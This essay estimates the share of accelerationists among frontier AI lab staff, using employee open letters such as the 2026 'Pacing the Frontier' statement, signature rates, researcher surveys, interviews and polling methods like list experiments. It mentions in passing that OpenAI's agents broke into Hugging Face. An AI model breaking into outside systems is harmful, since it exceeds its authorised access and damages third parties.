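At the three companies that opposed the bill, 37 employees are known to have supported it and six to have opposed it. These counts don't establish that supporters outnumbered opponents by six to one, because the supporters' statement was written for lab employees, while the veto letter was written on behalf of start-ups and developers of open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Lab employees who disliked the bill also had less need to sign anything, because their companies were already lobbying against it.

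The veto letter does help explain why other employees signed neither document. An OpenAI or Google employee who signed it was siding with management, so fear of the employer cannot explain why only two did. Either few of their colleagues felt strongly against the bill, or most people at a lab don't sign open letters on state legislation, whatever they think of it. The second explanation would also apply to the supporters' statement.

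Asking for a veto did not make someone an accelerationist either. The letter's drafters wrote that they were "all for thoughtful regulation" and that the bill fell short of that. Some signers commented more on the bill's design than on the speed of AI development. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wanted the state to regulate uses of AI and leave open-source models alone, and Eric Auld of Together AI called the bill premature but said he was "not dogmatic". Others came closer to the accelerationist view. Cole Roberts, who runs a healthcare start-up, wrote that the bill would slow the arrival of life-saving treatments.

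Open-source AI may also explain why Meta is the only company in the table where known opponents matched known supporters. Meta let anyone download its Llama models and argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if they could be held responsible for what others did with their code. A Meta researcher could have asked for a veto to protect that practice without holding any view on how fast AI should advance. With only seven people on the two lists, the even split could also be chance.

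## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement

Employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had more than ten times as many signatories as the 2024 statement on SB 1047, and nearly all were current staff. It is the largest count of lab opinion, and it at least concerns the speed of AI development.

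### What the signers asked for

The signers asked the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating this research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

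The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown, though many people thought they had. ABC30's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on a local station's website, reported that top staffers had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later. Someone can want that option and hope nobody ever uses it, so the number of signers is larger than the number of them who want AI to go slower today.

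### The count

The launch-day copy of the list has 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 worked at Microsoft, Amazon, the French lab Mistral and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Anthropic's staff made up 47% of the list, although OpenAI had nearly twice as many employees as Anthropic, according to LinkedIn.

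The total reached 1,171 the next day, 1,224 soon after, and more than 1,290 by about 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Willison (2026) gave the latest total, 1,324, on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. By then the signers included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The number of signers from OpenAI kept rising. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just fired, put it at 394 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

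About 86% of the 1,324 signatories had signed by the evening of the first day, so the organisers must have collected most of the names before publication. Only 190 more people signed over the next five days, when the statement was national news and any lab employee could still sign. Many of the people who didn't sign the SB 1047 statement may never have seen it. That explanation is weaker here, but it still partly applies, because a colleague's request to sign is more persuasive than a news article, and an additional signature adds less once a thousand people have signed.

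### Signature rates and their denominators

On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at each company by its LinkedIn headcount. His figures appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signature rate | Signers | LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
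| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which would also count mentions in job titles and comments. His totals are slightly higher than those in the launch-day copy, but using the copy's totals would lower Anthropic's rate only to 9.6%. The LinkedIn headcounts are less reliable because people write their own profiles and some forget to update them after leaving. If a fifth of the people listed under Anthropic no longer worked there, or never had, the company's rate would be about 12%.

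The figure for Google DeepMind has a worse problem, because Trask seems to have divided all 199 Google signers by DeepMind's staff alone. The list gives their employer as "Google", and only a few mention DeepMind in their job titles. The signers include a security chief for Google Cloud's media and entertainment customers and many software engineers who could work in any part of the company. If half of the 199 worked elsewhere at Google, DeepMind's rate would be about 1%. Across all of Google, which employs well over 100,000 people, the rate would be below 0.2%.

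Trask gave no rate for Meta. The 62 signers from Meta are well under 1% of its tens of thousands of employees, but most of those employees do not work on frontier models, and Meta does not seem to have published how many do.

### What the rates imply

The signature-rate formula requires an assumption about how many non-accelerationists signed (r0). If no accelerationist signed, Trask's figures imply the following shares of accelerationists.

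| Company | r0 = 5% | r0 = 10% | r0 = 20% | r0 = 50% | r0 = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | impossible | 2% | 51% | 80% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 67% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 61% | 81% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

The right-hand column gives the upper limit for each lab, and these limits rule out almost nothing. The entry for Anthropic at 5% is impossible because two groups that both signed at rates below 9.8% could not produce its overall rate of 9.8%.

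The estimates are very sensitive to r0 in the range where it most likely lies. At Anthropic, raising r0 from 10% to 20% moves the estimated share of accelerationists from almost zero to half the company. Choosing between those two values would require evidence other than the statement.

If r0, the signing rate among non-accelerationists, was the same at every lab, Google DeepMind has the largest share of accelerationists and Anthropic the smallest. If r0 differed between labs, the same observed rates could fit other rankings. For example, accelerationists could make up exactly 20% of staff at each lab if r0 was 12.3% at Anthropic, 4.2% at OpenAI and 2.4% at Google DeepMind. If r0 was 30% at Anthropic and 5% at OpenAI, Anthropic would have twice OpenAI's share of accelerationists.

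### Why Anthropic's rate was higher

Some of the gap probably comes from belief. On 4 June Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios, and people who worry about AI have had reasons to prefer working there.

Company policy could produce the same gap even if employees at the two companies held the same beliefs. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, but Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders also signed it themselves. At OpenAI, the most senior signers near the top of the list were Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. An employee with no strong opinion would have felt more encouraged to sign at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

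How the organisers recruited signatories may matter as much. Mowshowitz thought they had concentrated on senior people, and noted that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. Chief scientists tend to know each other, and a request from the head of a team reaches the whole team. If the organisers had more friends at Anthropic than at Google, they would have collected more signatures at Anthropic even if staff at both companies held the same views. The order in which people signed, or a record of who asked whom, would help settle this, but neither seems to be public.

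Differences in the mix of jobs probably don't explain all of the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's signing rates. The signers included recruiters, account executives and a lawyer, but most of those who gave a title had technical jobs. If 20% of research staff and 1% of everyone else signed at both companies, research staff would have to make up 46% of Anthropic and only 12% of OpenAI to produce the observed rates. OpenAI may have hired more salespeople, but a fourfold difference in the share of research staff is hard to believe.

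On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). He also told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Fourteen of Meta's 62 signers (23%) left a public comment on the launch list, compared with 22 of Anthropic's 533 (4%). People who sign against their chief executive's stated views have probably thought harder about it, so each Meta signature is better evidence of a sincere view than each Anthropic one.

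### What the signers wrote

The launch list included 70 comments, all made in a personal capacity. They came from about 6% of the signers, presumably those with the most to say.

Some were frightened. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, pointed out that the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague David Clyde was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An anonymous Anthropic employee described an internal debate about whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or four.

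Others signed as a precaution. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that AI systems do more of his team's work every month and that he isn't sure where this stops. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but called having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected good outcomes but thought bad ones were likely enough to prepare for.

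A few signatories had reservations about deliberate pacing. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called it "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. She wrote that it "could do more harm than good" if badly designed, a worry Danny Sawyer of Google shared. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands, but he signed because he thought an improvised mechanism would be worse. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should shift research toward safety, not reduce it.

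On a strict reading, four of the 70 commenters wanted a slowdown soon: Clyde, Leo Gao of OpenAI, Jeff Klingner of Google and Luke Bennett of Anthropic. A looser reading would add people such as Max Kaufmann of Anthropic, who wrote that things are going too fast, and might bring the number to about ten. None of the commenters asked for AI to go faster. These proportions are not reliable estimates for all the signers, and are even less reliable for the labs' employees as a whole, because an accelerationist who signed a statement calling for control of the pace would have had little reason to reveal that view in a comment.

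### Could an accelerationist sign?

An accelerationist who thinks any slowdown would do net harm could not honestly sign, because the statement says that society may need to buy time. But people can want faster AI today and still accept a slowdown once AI systems start improving themselves. Vie McCoy, an OpenAI signer who promised "my accelerationist followers" to fight any permanent pause, comes close to this position. Song's and Sawyer's reasoning gives accelerationists another reason to sign. Someone who expects a panicked government to impose a slowdown after a disaster may prefer that experts design one beforehand, so that it does less damage. Other signers may have signed only because their boss did.

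Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that fears AI will kill everyone, criticized the wording as too soft. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape their test environments, while signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to keep it that way, because more people, and more important people, would sign. The ambiguity was probably good politics, but it made a signature less informative because people could sign for incompatible reasons.

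The estimates would be higher if even a few accelerationists signed. If 4% of OpenAI's non-accelerationists signed and no accelerationists did, accelerationists make up about 16% of the company. If 2% of accelerationists also signed, they make up about 33%.

### The companies' part and the charge of bad faith

Axios reported that on 29 July Altman told reporters in Washington that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language. OpenAI hedged its endorsement, saying that at some future point progress may be so fast that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work.

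According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI and one of the three it later fired, coined the term "pacing". This suggests that the statement came from staff, though Altman's remark can suggest that management wrote it and staff signed it. Either way, signing carried little risk in July. Fifteen OpenAI employees had supported SB 1047 against their employer in 2024, while the more than 300 who signed in 2026 took a position that their employer shared. Management's approval makes the number more trustworthy by removing one reason for cautious employees to stay silent, but it also attracts people who want to please their managers.

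Critics questioned the companies' motives, and The Next Web collected the main objections. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." The charge has some force against Amodei, who runs a lab, though none against a junior engineer, who can quit but can't stop the company. The signers had also offered a reply in the statement, that a lab that stops alone leaves the race to its rivals. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. This is a good objection to pacing by American labs alone, but the signers had asked for an international effort. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, commented that China had indicated it wanted to collaborate on safety.

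Other critics suspected that the leading labs wanted rules that would keep competitors out. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive". The signers proposed no licences or entry requirements, though the tools they asked for could become both. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who described his endorsement as conflicted, wrote that he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Employees with shares in a leading lab would profit if a slowdown preserved its lead, so some may have signed for financial reasons. Signing for such reasons would not show whether the person thinks AI is dangerous, but it would still be odd for someone who wanted every lab to go as fast as possible.

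In October a conservative student newspaper accused the effective altruism movement of orchestrating the whole campaign. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced the personal and financial ties of Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two nonprofits that had given the statement organisational support. One of Guidelight's leaders had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and two of Encode's funders have links to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to the movement. The ties may all be real, but they concern the organisers, and almost every open letter has organisers who care about its subject. Nobody has shown that the 1,300 people who signed were deceived or didn't mean it. The accusation still matters for estimating lab opinion. If the organisers drew on effective altruist circles, employees in those circles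 were more likely to be asked to sign, and they are also the least likely to be accelerationists.

### The February letter on military AI

Five months before the pacing statement, Google and OpenAI staff signed a different letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in support of Anthropic, which had refused to let the U.S. military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on 27 February. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported nearly a thousand after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

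The pacing statement had 521 signers from Google and OpenAI at launch, or about 590 if OpenAI's later total of 394 replaces its launch figure. The military letter drew far more names from the two companies, even though both were reportedly negotiating for the contract that Anthropic had turned down. Even if everyone at the two companies who signed the pacing statement in July had also signed the military letter in February, some 400 people signed only the military letter. Some may have left by July, and some of the Google staff may have cared about weapons but not about frontier research. A few may have been accelerationists, since a person can oppose autonomous weapons and still want AI as fast as possible.

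The military letter also gives a rough idea of what share of lab employees sign a letter they agree with. A thousand signers would be about 5% of the 20,692 people whom LinkedIn listed at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If non-accelerationists signed the pacing statement at that rate, accelerationists would make up 33% of OpenAI and 61% of Google DeepMind, based on the table above. But not everyone agreed with the military letter. If only half of the staff did, 10% of those who agreed signed it, and the accelerationist shares would be 67% and 81%. The February signers also came from the whole of Google, which makes 5% too high. The letter is a weak guide to r0, but no better one seems to exist.

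### xAI's absence and the missing counter-letter

The launch list has no signer from xAI, the lab that Elon Musk merged into SpaceX, and Mowshowitz called the absence conspicuous. If even one in a thousand of xAI's non-accelerationists had been willing to sign and no accelerationists were, a signing rate of zero would imply, under the formula, that everyone at the company was an accelerationist. It is far more likely that r0, the signing rate among non-accelerationists, was also about zero, because nobody had asked xAI's staff to sign or because they feared Musk's reaction.

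When Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the labs to pace their progress, Musk responded, "Dario is right," as quoted in The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. xAI had also supported SB 1047 in 2024, and its head of legal had signed the employees' statement supporting the bill. There is no later breakdown by employer, so it is unclear whether any xAI staff joined the pacing statement after July.

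No comparable letter by lab employees against pacing seems to have appeared by November 2026. The closest is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July that Microsoft organised. Its signatories argued against restricting downloadable (open-weight) models. They warned that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. The letter is compatible with the Pacing the Frontier statement, since a government could allow downloads of existing models while slowing the training of new ones. OpenAI supported both, although The Next Web saw them as opposites. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter and published its own position three days later, according to Willison. The 235 signatories were companies, so the letter doesn't show how many of their employees agreed.

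The lack of a counter-letter is only slight evidence that accelerationists are few. People rarely organise to ask for the status quo, and accelerationists already had what they wanted in July, as the labs were moving fast and the Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would weaken the United States against China. A lab employee opposing the statement would also have had to contradict 1,300 colleagues, as well as Amodei at Anthropic or Altman at OpenAI.

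Speaking up for pacing has since become harder at OpenAI. The company fired Tomek Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, all three signers, around the start of October. They denied leaking information about new model designs to the press, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The dispute was not about the statement, and the three had an interest in their own version of it. But OpenAI staff would now be more afraid to sign a second pacing letter, so fewer signatures would not mean that more of them had become accelerationists. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* described a group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff, which has begun helping lab employees who want to organise. If such groups ever publish membership figures, those figures would cover people who had taken a greater risk than signing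 a statement.

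## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers and lab staff

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey that asked employees of a frontier lab how fast companies should develop AI. Economists have polled staff at AI companies, but about AI's effect on growth and employment. The closest evidence comes from surveys that asked AI scientists in general about speed, most of whom probably work outside frontier labs, and from interviews with small numbers of lab staff, mainly about risk.

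### The 2023 survey of AI authors

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it emailed people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It offered $50 for a reply and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a 15% response rate. It asked respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

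| Preferred rate | Chose this rate | Chose this rate or a faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 38.4% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 65.3% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 95.2% |
| Much slower | 4.8% | 100% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower progress (34.7%). The 15.6% who chose "much faster" come closest to wanting AI as fast as possible. If the "somewhat faster" group also counts as leaning towards an accelerationist view, the share rises to 38.4%.

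Respondents were told to assume that all projects would change speed together, so an engineer who races only because rival labs will could honestly answer "slower". In this respect, the question is better than any of the open letters.

Accelerationists also believe that deliberate slowing does more harm than good, but AI Impacts did not ask about that. Someone could feel most hopeful about fast progress and still want governments to be able to slow it in an emergency, so 38% is probably too high. The answers are also relative to the speed of AI progress in October 2023. If progress has sped up since then, a person who chose "somewhat faster" might now choose "current speed" without having changed their mind.

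The survey also shows that researchers who fear catastrophe do not all want slower progress. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Only 34.7% wanted slower progress, so at least 6% of respondents thought the risk was that high and still did not want AI to slow down. Using the 51% figure, the minimum is 16%.

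### How much the authors resemble lab staff

Grace and colleagues did not break down the answers on speed by workplace, but they did for some other questions, and the differences were small. Researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median of 5% for the risk of extinction. Asked to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, the median industry researcher gave 12.75% to "extremely good" and 30% to "on balance good", compared with 10% and 25% for the median academic. Both gave 5% to "extremely bad". Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, which might make them slightly keener on speed. The team has published the anonymised responses, so someone could calculate the split on speed if the file records where each person worked.

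The team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and found that industry researchers were also less likely to respond. Their response rate was 61% of the average, which suggests that about 9% of them responded.

Correcting for industry's underrepresentation among respondents would barely change the result. Suppose 30% of the people AI Impacts invited worked in industry, and half of them wanted faster progress. Industry would then make up only 18% of respondents, and about 36% of the other respondents must have wanted faster progress to produce the overall 38%. Weighting industry back up to 30% raises the total from 38% to 40%.

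A larger problem is that "industry" covers much more than the frontier labs. It includes people who design chips, detect bank fraud or look for new drugs. Their views might be no closer to those of OpenAI's staff than a professor's are.

The signature rates for *Pacing the Frontier* provide a limited check on the survey's range. If 38% of staff at each lab were accelerationists and none of them signed, then 16% of the other employees signed at Anthropic and 5% at OpenAI. If 16% were accelerationists, those figures would be 12% and 4%. All four rates are believable, so the letter is not evidence for or against the survey's range for lab staff.

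### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents' median estimate of the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster rose from 5% to 10%, and the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. Nobody appears to have reported a new result for the question on speed, so the 2023 figures are the latest available.

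The new edition is also less informative about the labs. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, so it cannot invite lab employees who publish nothing, and the frontier companies have been publishing less at the conferences it uses. Portfolio reported that the survey team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at those companies.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported another survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If so, fewer than half of those surveyed can be accelerationists. The share is higher than the 34.7% who wanted slower progress in 2023, but the two surveys asked different questions. "Frontier development" is narrower than "global AI progress", and a researcher might want to slow a few companies while hoping that the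 rest of the field speeds up. Some of the difference may be a real change of opinion, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic's chief executive had called for pacing that September, but the surveys can't show how much.

The wording closest to the accelerationist view comes from a much smaller survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when "we should build AGI", which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents could choose one of four answers:

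- never
- "eventually, but not soon"
- "soon, but not as fast as possible"
- "as fast as possible"

Unlike the AI Impacts survey, Field's survey included the extreme position as a plainly worded answer. But people who chose "soon" might also want AI development to go faster than it does now, so counting only those who chose the last answer could undercount accelerationists.

About two-thirds of his respondents were academics, and only 16%, or about 18 people, worked in industry. He found little agreement within or between professional groups. Industry respondents varied more in their preferences than safety researchers, who mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Even a random sample of 18 people in the industry could be off by 23 percentage points in either direction.

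Answers to Field's other questions help explain why some respondents wanted AGI sooner. Those respondents were more likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Yet industry respondents averaged only 1.86 on the statement that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, the lowest of the three groups. The small sample makes these differences uncertain, but industry respondents seem to doubt the risks without opposing safety work.

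An earlier survey deliberately included lab staff, but it asked about good practice at AI labs, not accelerationist views. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute then based in Oxford, sent 50 statements to 92 experts from the labs, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied (55%) agreed, on average, with every statement. Almost everyone thought that labs should assess a model's risks before releasing it and let outsiders audit it. Someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible could also support these measures, particularly if they expect an accident to bring stricter rules. GovAI also chose to invite people who were already involved in debates about governance.

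### Interviews with lab staff

In 2024 Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, published a report on AI risk that the US State Department had commissioned. Its staff had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of several frontier labs. Some of those employees privately gave estimates, ranging from 4% to 20%, of the chance that an AI incident would cause irreversible global harm that year. Gladstone cautioned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. They show that some lab employees were seriously worried, but not how many. AI Impacts' results also suggest that a worried employee could still be an accelerationist.

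The most detailed interviews come from a later study by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, Field interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a frontier lab, four had done so before, and the others were mostly academics. The interviews covered whether AI will come to do AI research by itself, whether companies would release such systems, and what governments should do about it.

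Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. At least six of the 11 current and former lab researchers must have agreed, since only five participants did not. But someone who recognises this risk may still want AI to advance quickly, and Field and colleagues did not report how many participants wanted AI to speed up or slow down.

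The closest they came was a discussion of "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Participants disagreed on whether such limits were a good idea, although almost all favoured making the labs more transparent. One lab researcher objected that a fixed threshold might turn out to be harmless once AI reached it, in which case "we may be actively harming ourselves actually by banning future progress". He was criticising rules that can't adapt and wanted "dynamic" governance instead, though his objection sounds like the belief that slowing does more harm than good. Another lab researcher thought that checking whether companies obeyed the rules would be a nightmare. Either might support a slowdown that was flexible and easy to verify.

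The interviews are more useful on how opinion forms inside the labs. All seven current lab researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and some said their managers encourage these discussions. Academics described the opposite, and one said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also said that academics who strongly believe in the technology tend to leave for the labs. If the labs attract believers, their staff probably expect faster progress than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. They may also want faster progress, or they may be more frightened by what they expect.

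Participants generally said their colleagues held similar views. This resembles an unnamed source's claim to The Free Press that nearly all of OpenAI's staff were e/acc, though the participants at least worked at the places they were describing. People tend to talk most with colleagues who agree with them, so neither account is a good substitute for asking the colleagues directly.

Seven people are also too few to estimate a share. If Field and colleagues had picked seven lab employees at random and found no accelerationist among them, accelerationists could still make up 35% of staff. The sample was not random, either. The team recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. This was a sensible way to collect a range of arguments, but the resulting proportions cannot be used to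 estimate opinion at the labs. Two earlier studies that they cite were smaller, with eight and five researchers, and mainly covered what might hold back automated research.

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research began publishing video interviews with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When the Czech technology site SMARTmania published its report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 12 of the 22 interviews were online. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

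Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative, so its 12 interviews are weak evidence that the labs employ hardly any accelerationists. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. An accelerationist at one of these labs may never have been invited, and would have had little reason to accept an invitation from an organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI. The only person from Anthropic in the series, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company.

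### The Cerebral Valley poll

Other polls are easy to mistake for evidence about lab staff because the respondents work in AI. The organisers of the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a conference held in San Francisco in November 2025, polled the audience anonymously. According to The Verge, more than 300 people answered. Most were company founders. Investors were the next largest group, and the rest included product leaders, engineers and journalists.

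The questions that The Verge reported were about money and dates. The median respondent expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $30 billion by the end of 2026 and Nvidia to be worth $6 trillion. An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI then provided for an expert panel to declare when AGI had arrived, and respondents most often guessed that it would do so in 2030. Respondents ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second among private companies they would like to invest in.

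None of this is about how fast AI should advance, but the conference could easily be used to support a claim about it. Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025) described an optimistic gathering with few worries about an AI apocalypse in *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears*, an article in the organisers' own newsletter. Most attendees build products on AI models or invest in companies that do, though the headline's "AI leaders" might suggest the people who train the models. Many would profit from better and cheaper models, but some must also fear that the next release will make their start-up obsolete.

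If 15 of the 300 people in the audience had worked at frontier labs, the poll would contain only 15 answers from the relevant group, no matter how many other founders took part.

### What a sound measurement would need

A pollster would have to start with a list of everyone at a lab and choose people from it at random, so that each employee had the same chance of being asked. Chance alone would then make the result differ a little from the true share. The margin of error describes how much. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

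margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when p is 50%. For a sample of 400, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 400), or 4.9 percentage points, so about 95 of 100 such samples would give a result within five points of the true share. If 20% of the sample were accelerationists, the margin would be about four points.

A sample of 400 is almost as accurate for a lab of 10,000 people as for one of 2,000, but a pollster who wanted to compare labs would need about 400 people at each. If the 400 were spread evenly over three labs, the margin of error for each would be between eight and nine points, too wide to tell a lab with 20% accelerationists from one with 25%.

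The formula covers only the error that comes from chance, and in most surveys in this field, the people who don't reply are a much bigger source of error. AI Impacts' question on speed probably has a margin of error below four points, even if only 650 people answered it, but it is still a poor guide to the views of OpenAI's staff. Suppose a pollster invites 4,000 lab employees, 400 reply, and 30% of those are accelerationists. If none of the other 3,600 are accelerationists, the true share is 3% (120 of 4,000), and if all of them are, it is 93%. If 80% had replied and 30% of those were accelerationists, the true share would be between 24% and 44%.

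Even a bias less extreme than these can distort the results a lot. If 30% of staff are accelerationists and they are half as likely to reply as everyone else, the survey will show 18%. The direction of the bias is also unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI experts may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Field worried that people already interested in AI safety had been more likely to answer his survey.

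Outside pollsters struggle to get high response rates. AI Impacts got 15% with a $50 reward, and about 9% among industry researchers. At 9%, a pollster would have to invite about 4,400 people to get 400 replies, which is nearly four-fifths of everyone LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July 2026. A lab could get a much higher rate by surveying its own staff, and only the lab has a complete list of them. But employees might doubt that their answers were anonymous, so an independent organisation would probably have to collect them and agree never to report results for small teams.

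The wording of the questions matters almost as much. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others for the chance that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Answers about the pace of AI could be just as sensitive to wording. A good pollster would ask separately whether AI should go faster than it does today and whether a deliberate slowdown would do more harm than good, and would count as accelerationists only people who said yes to both. The pollster would also tell respondents, as AI Impacts did, to assume that every project changes speed together, and would ask about their jobs in order to report research staff separately from everyone else.

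### List experiments

Even a perfect sample will mislead if people hide their views. Preference falsification could lead employees to overstate or understate their support for accelerationism, depending on the lab. Pollsters address this with list experiments, in which respondents never have to state the sensitive opinion.

The pollster splits the sample at random into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, such as "I eat lunch at my desk most days". The other sees the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI should progress faster than it does now". People report only how many statements they agree with, so an answer of "three" doesn't reveal which three. Because the split is random, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average, and any difference between their average counts must come from the fifth.

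If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the extra 0.3 per person means that 30% of the second group agreed with the sensitive one.

Secrecy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. Suppose that each group has 200 people and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that they typically differ from the average by about one statement. The margin is

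1.96 × √(1²/200 + 1²/200) = 0.196

or about 20 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. A direct question to the same 400 people would have had a margin of five points. Since the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample, the list experiment would need 16 times as many people, or 6,400, to be as precise, and LinkedIn listed only 5,567 at Anthropic.

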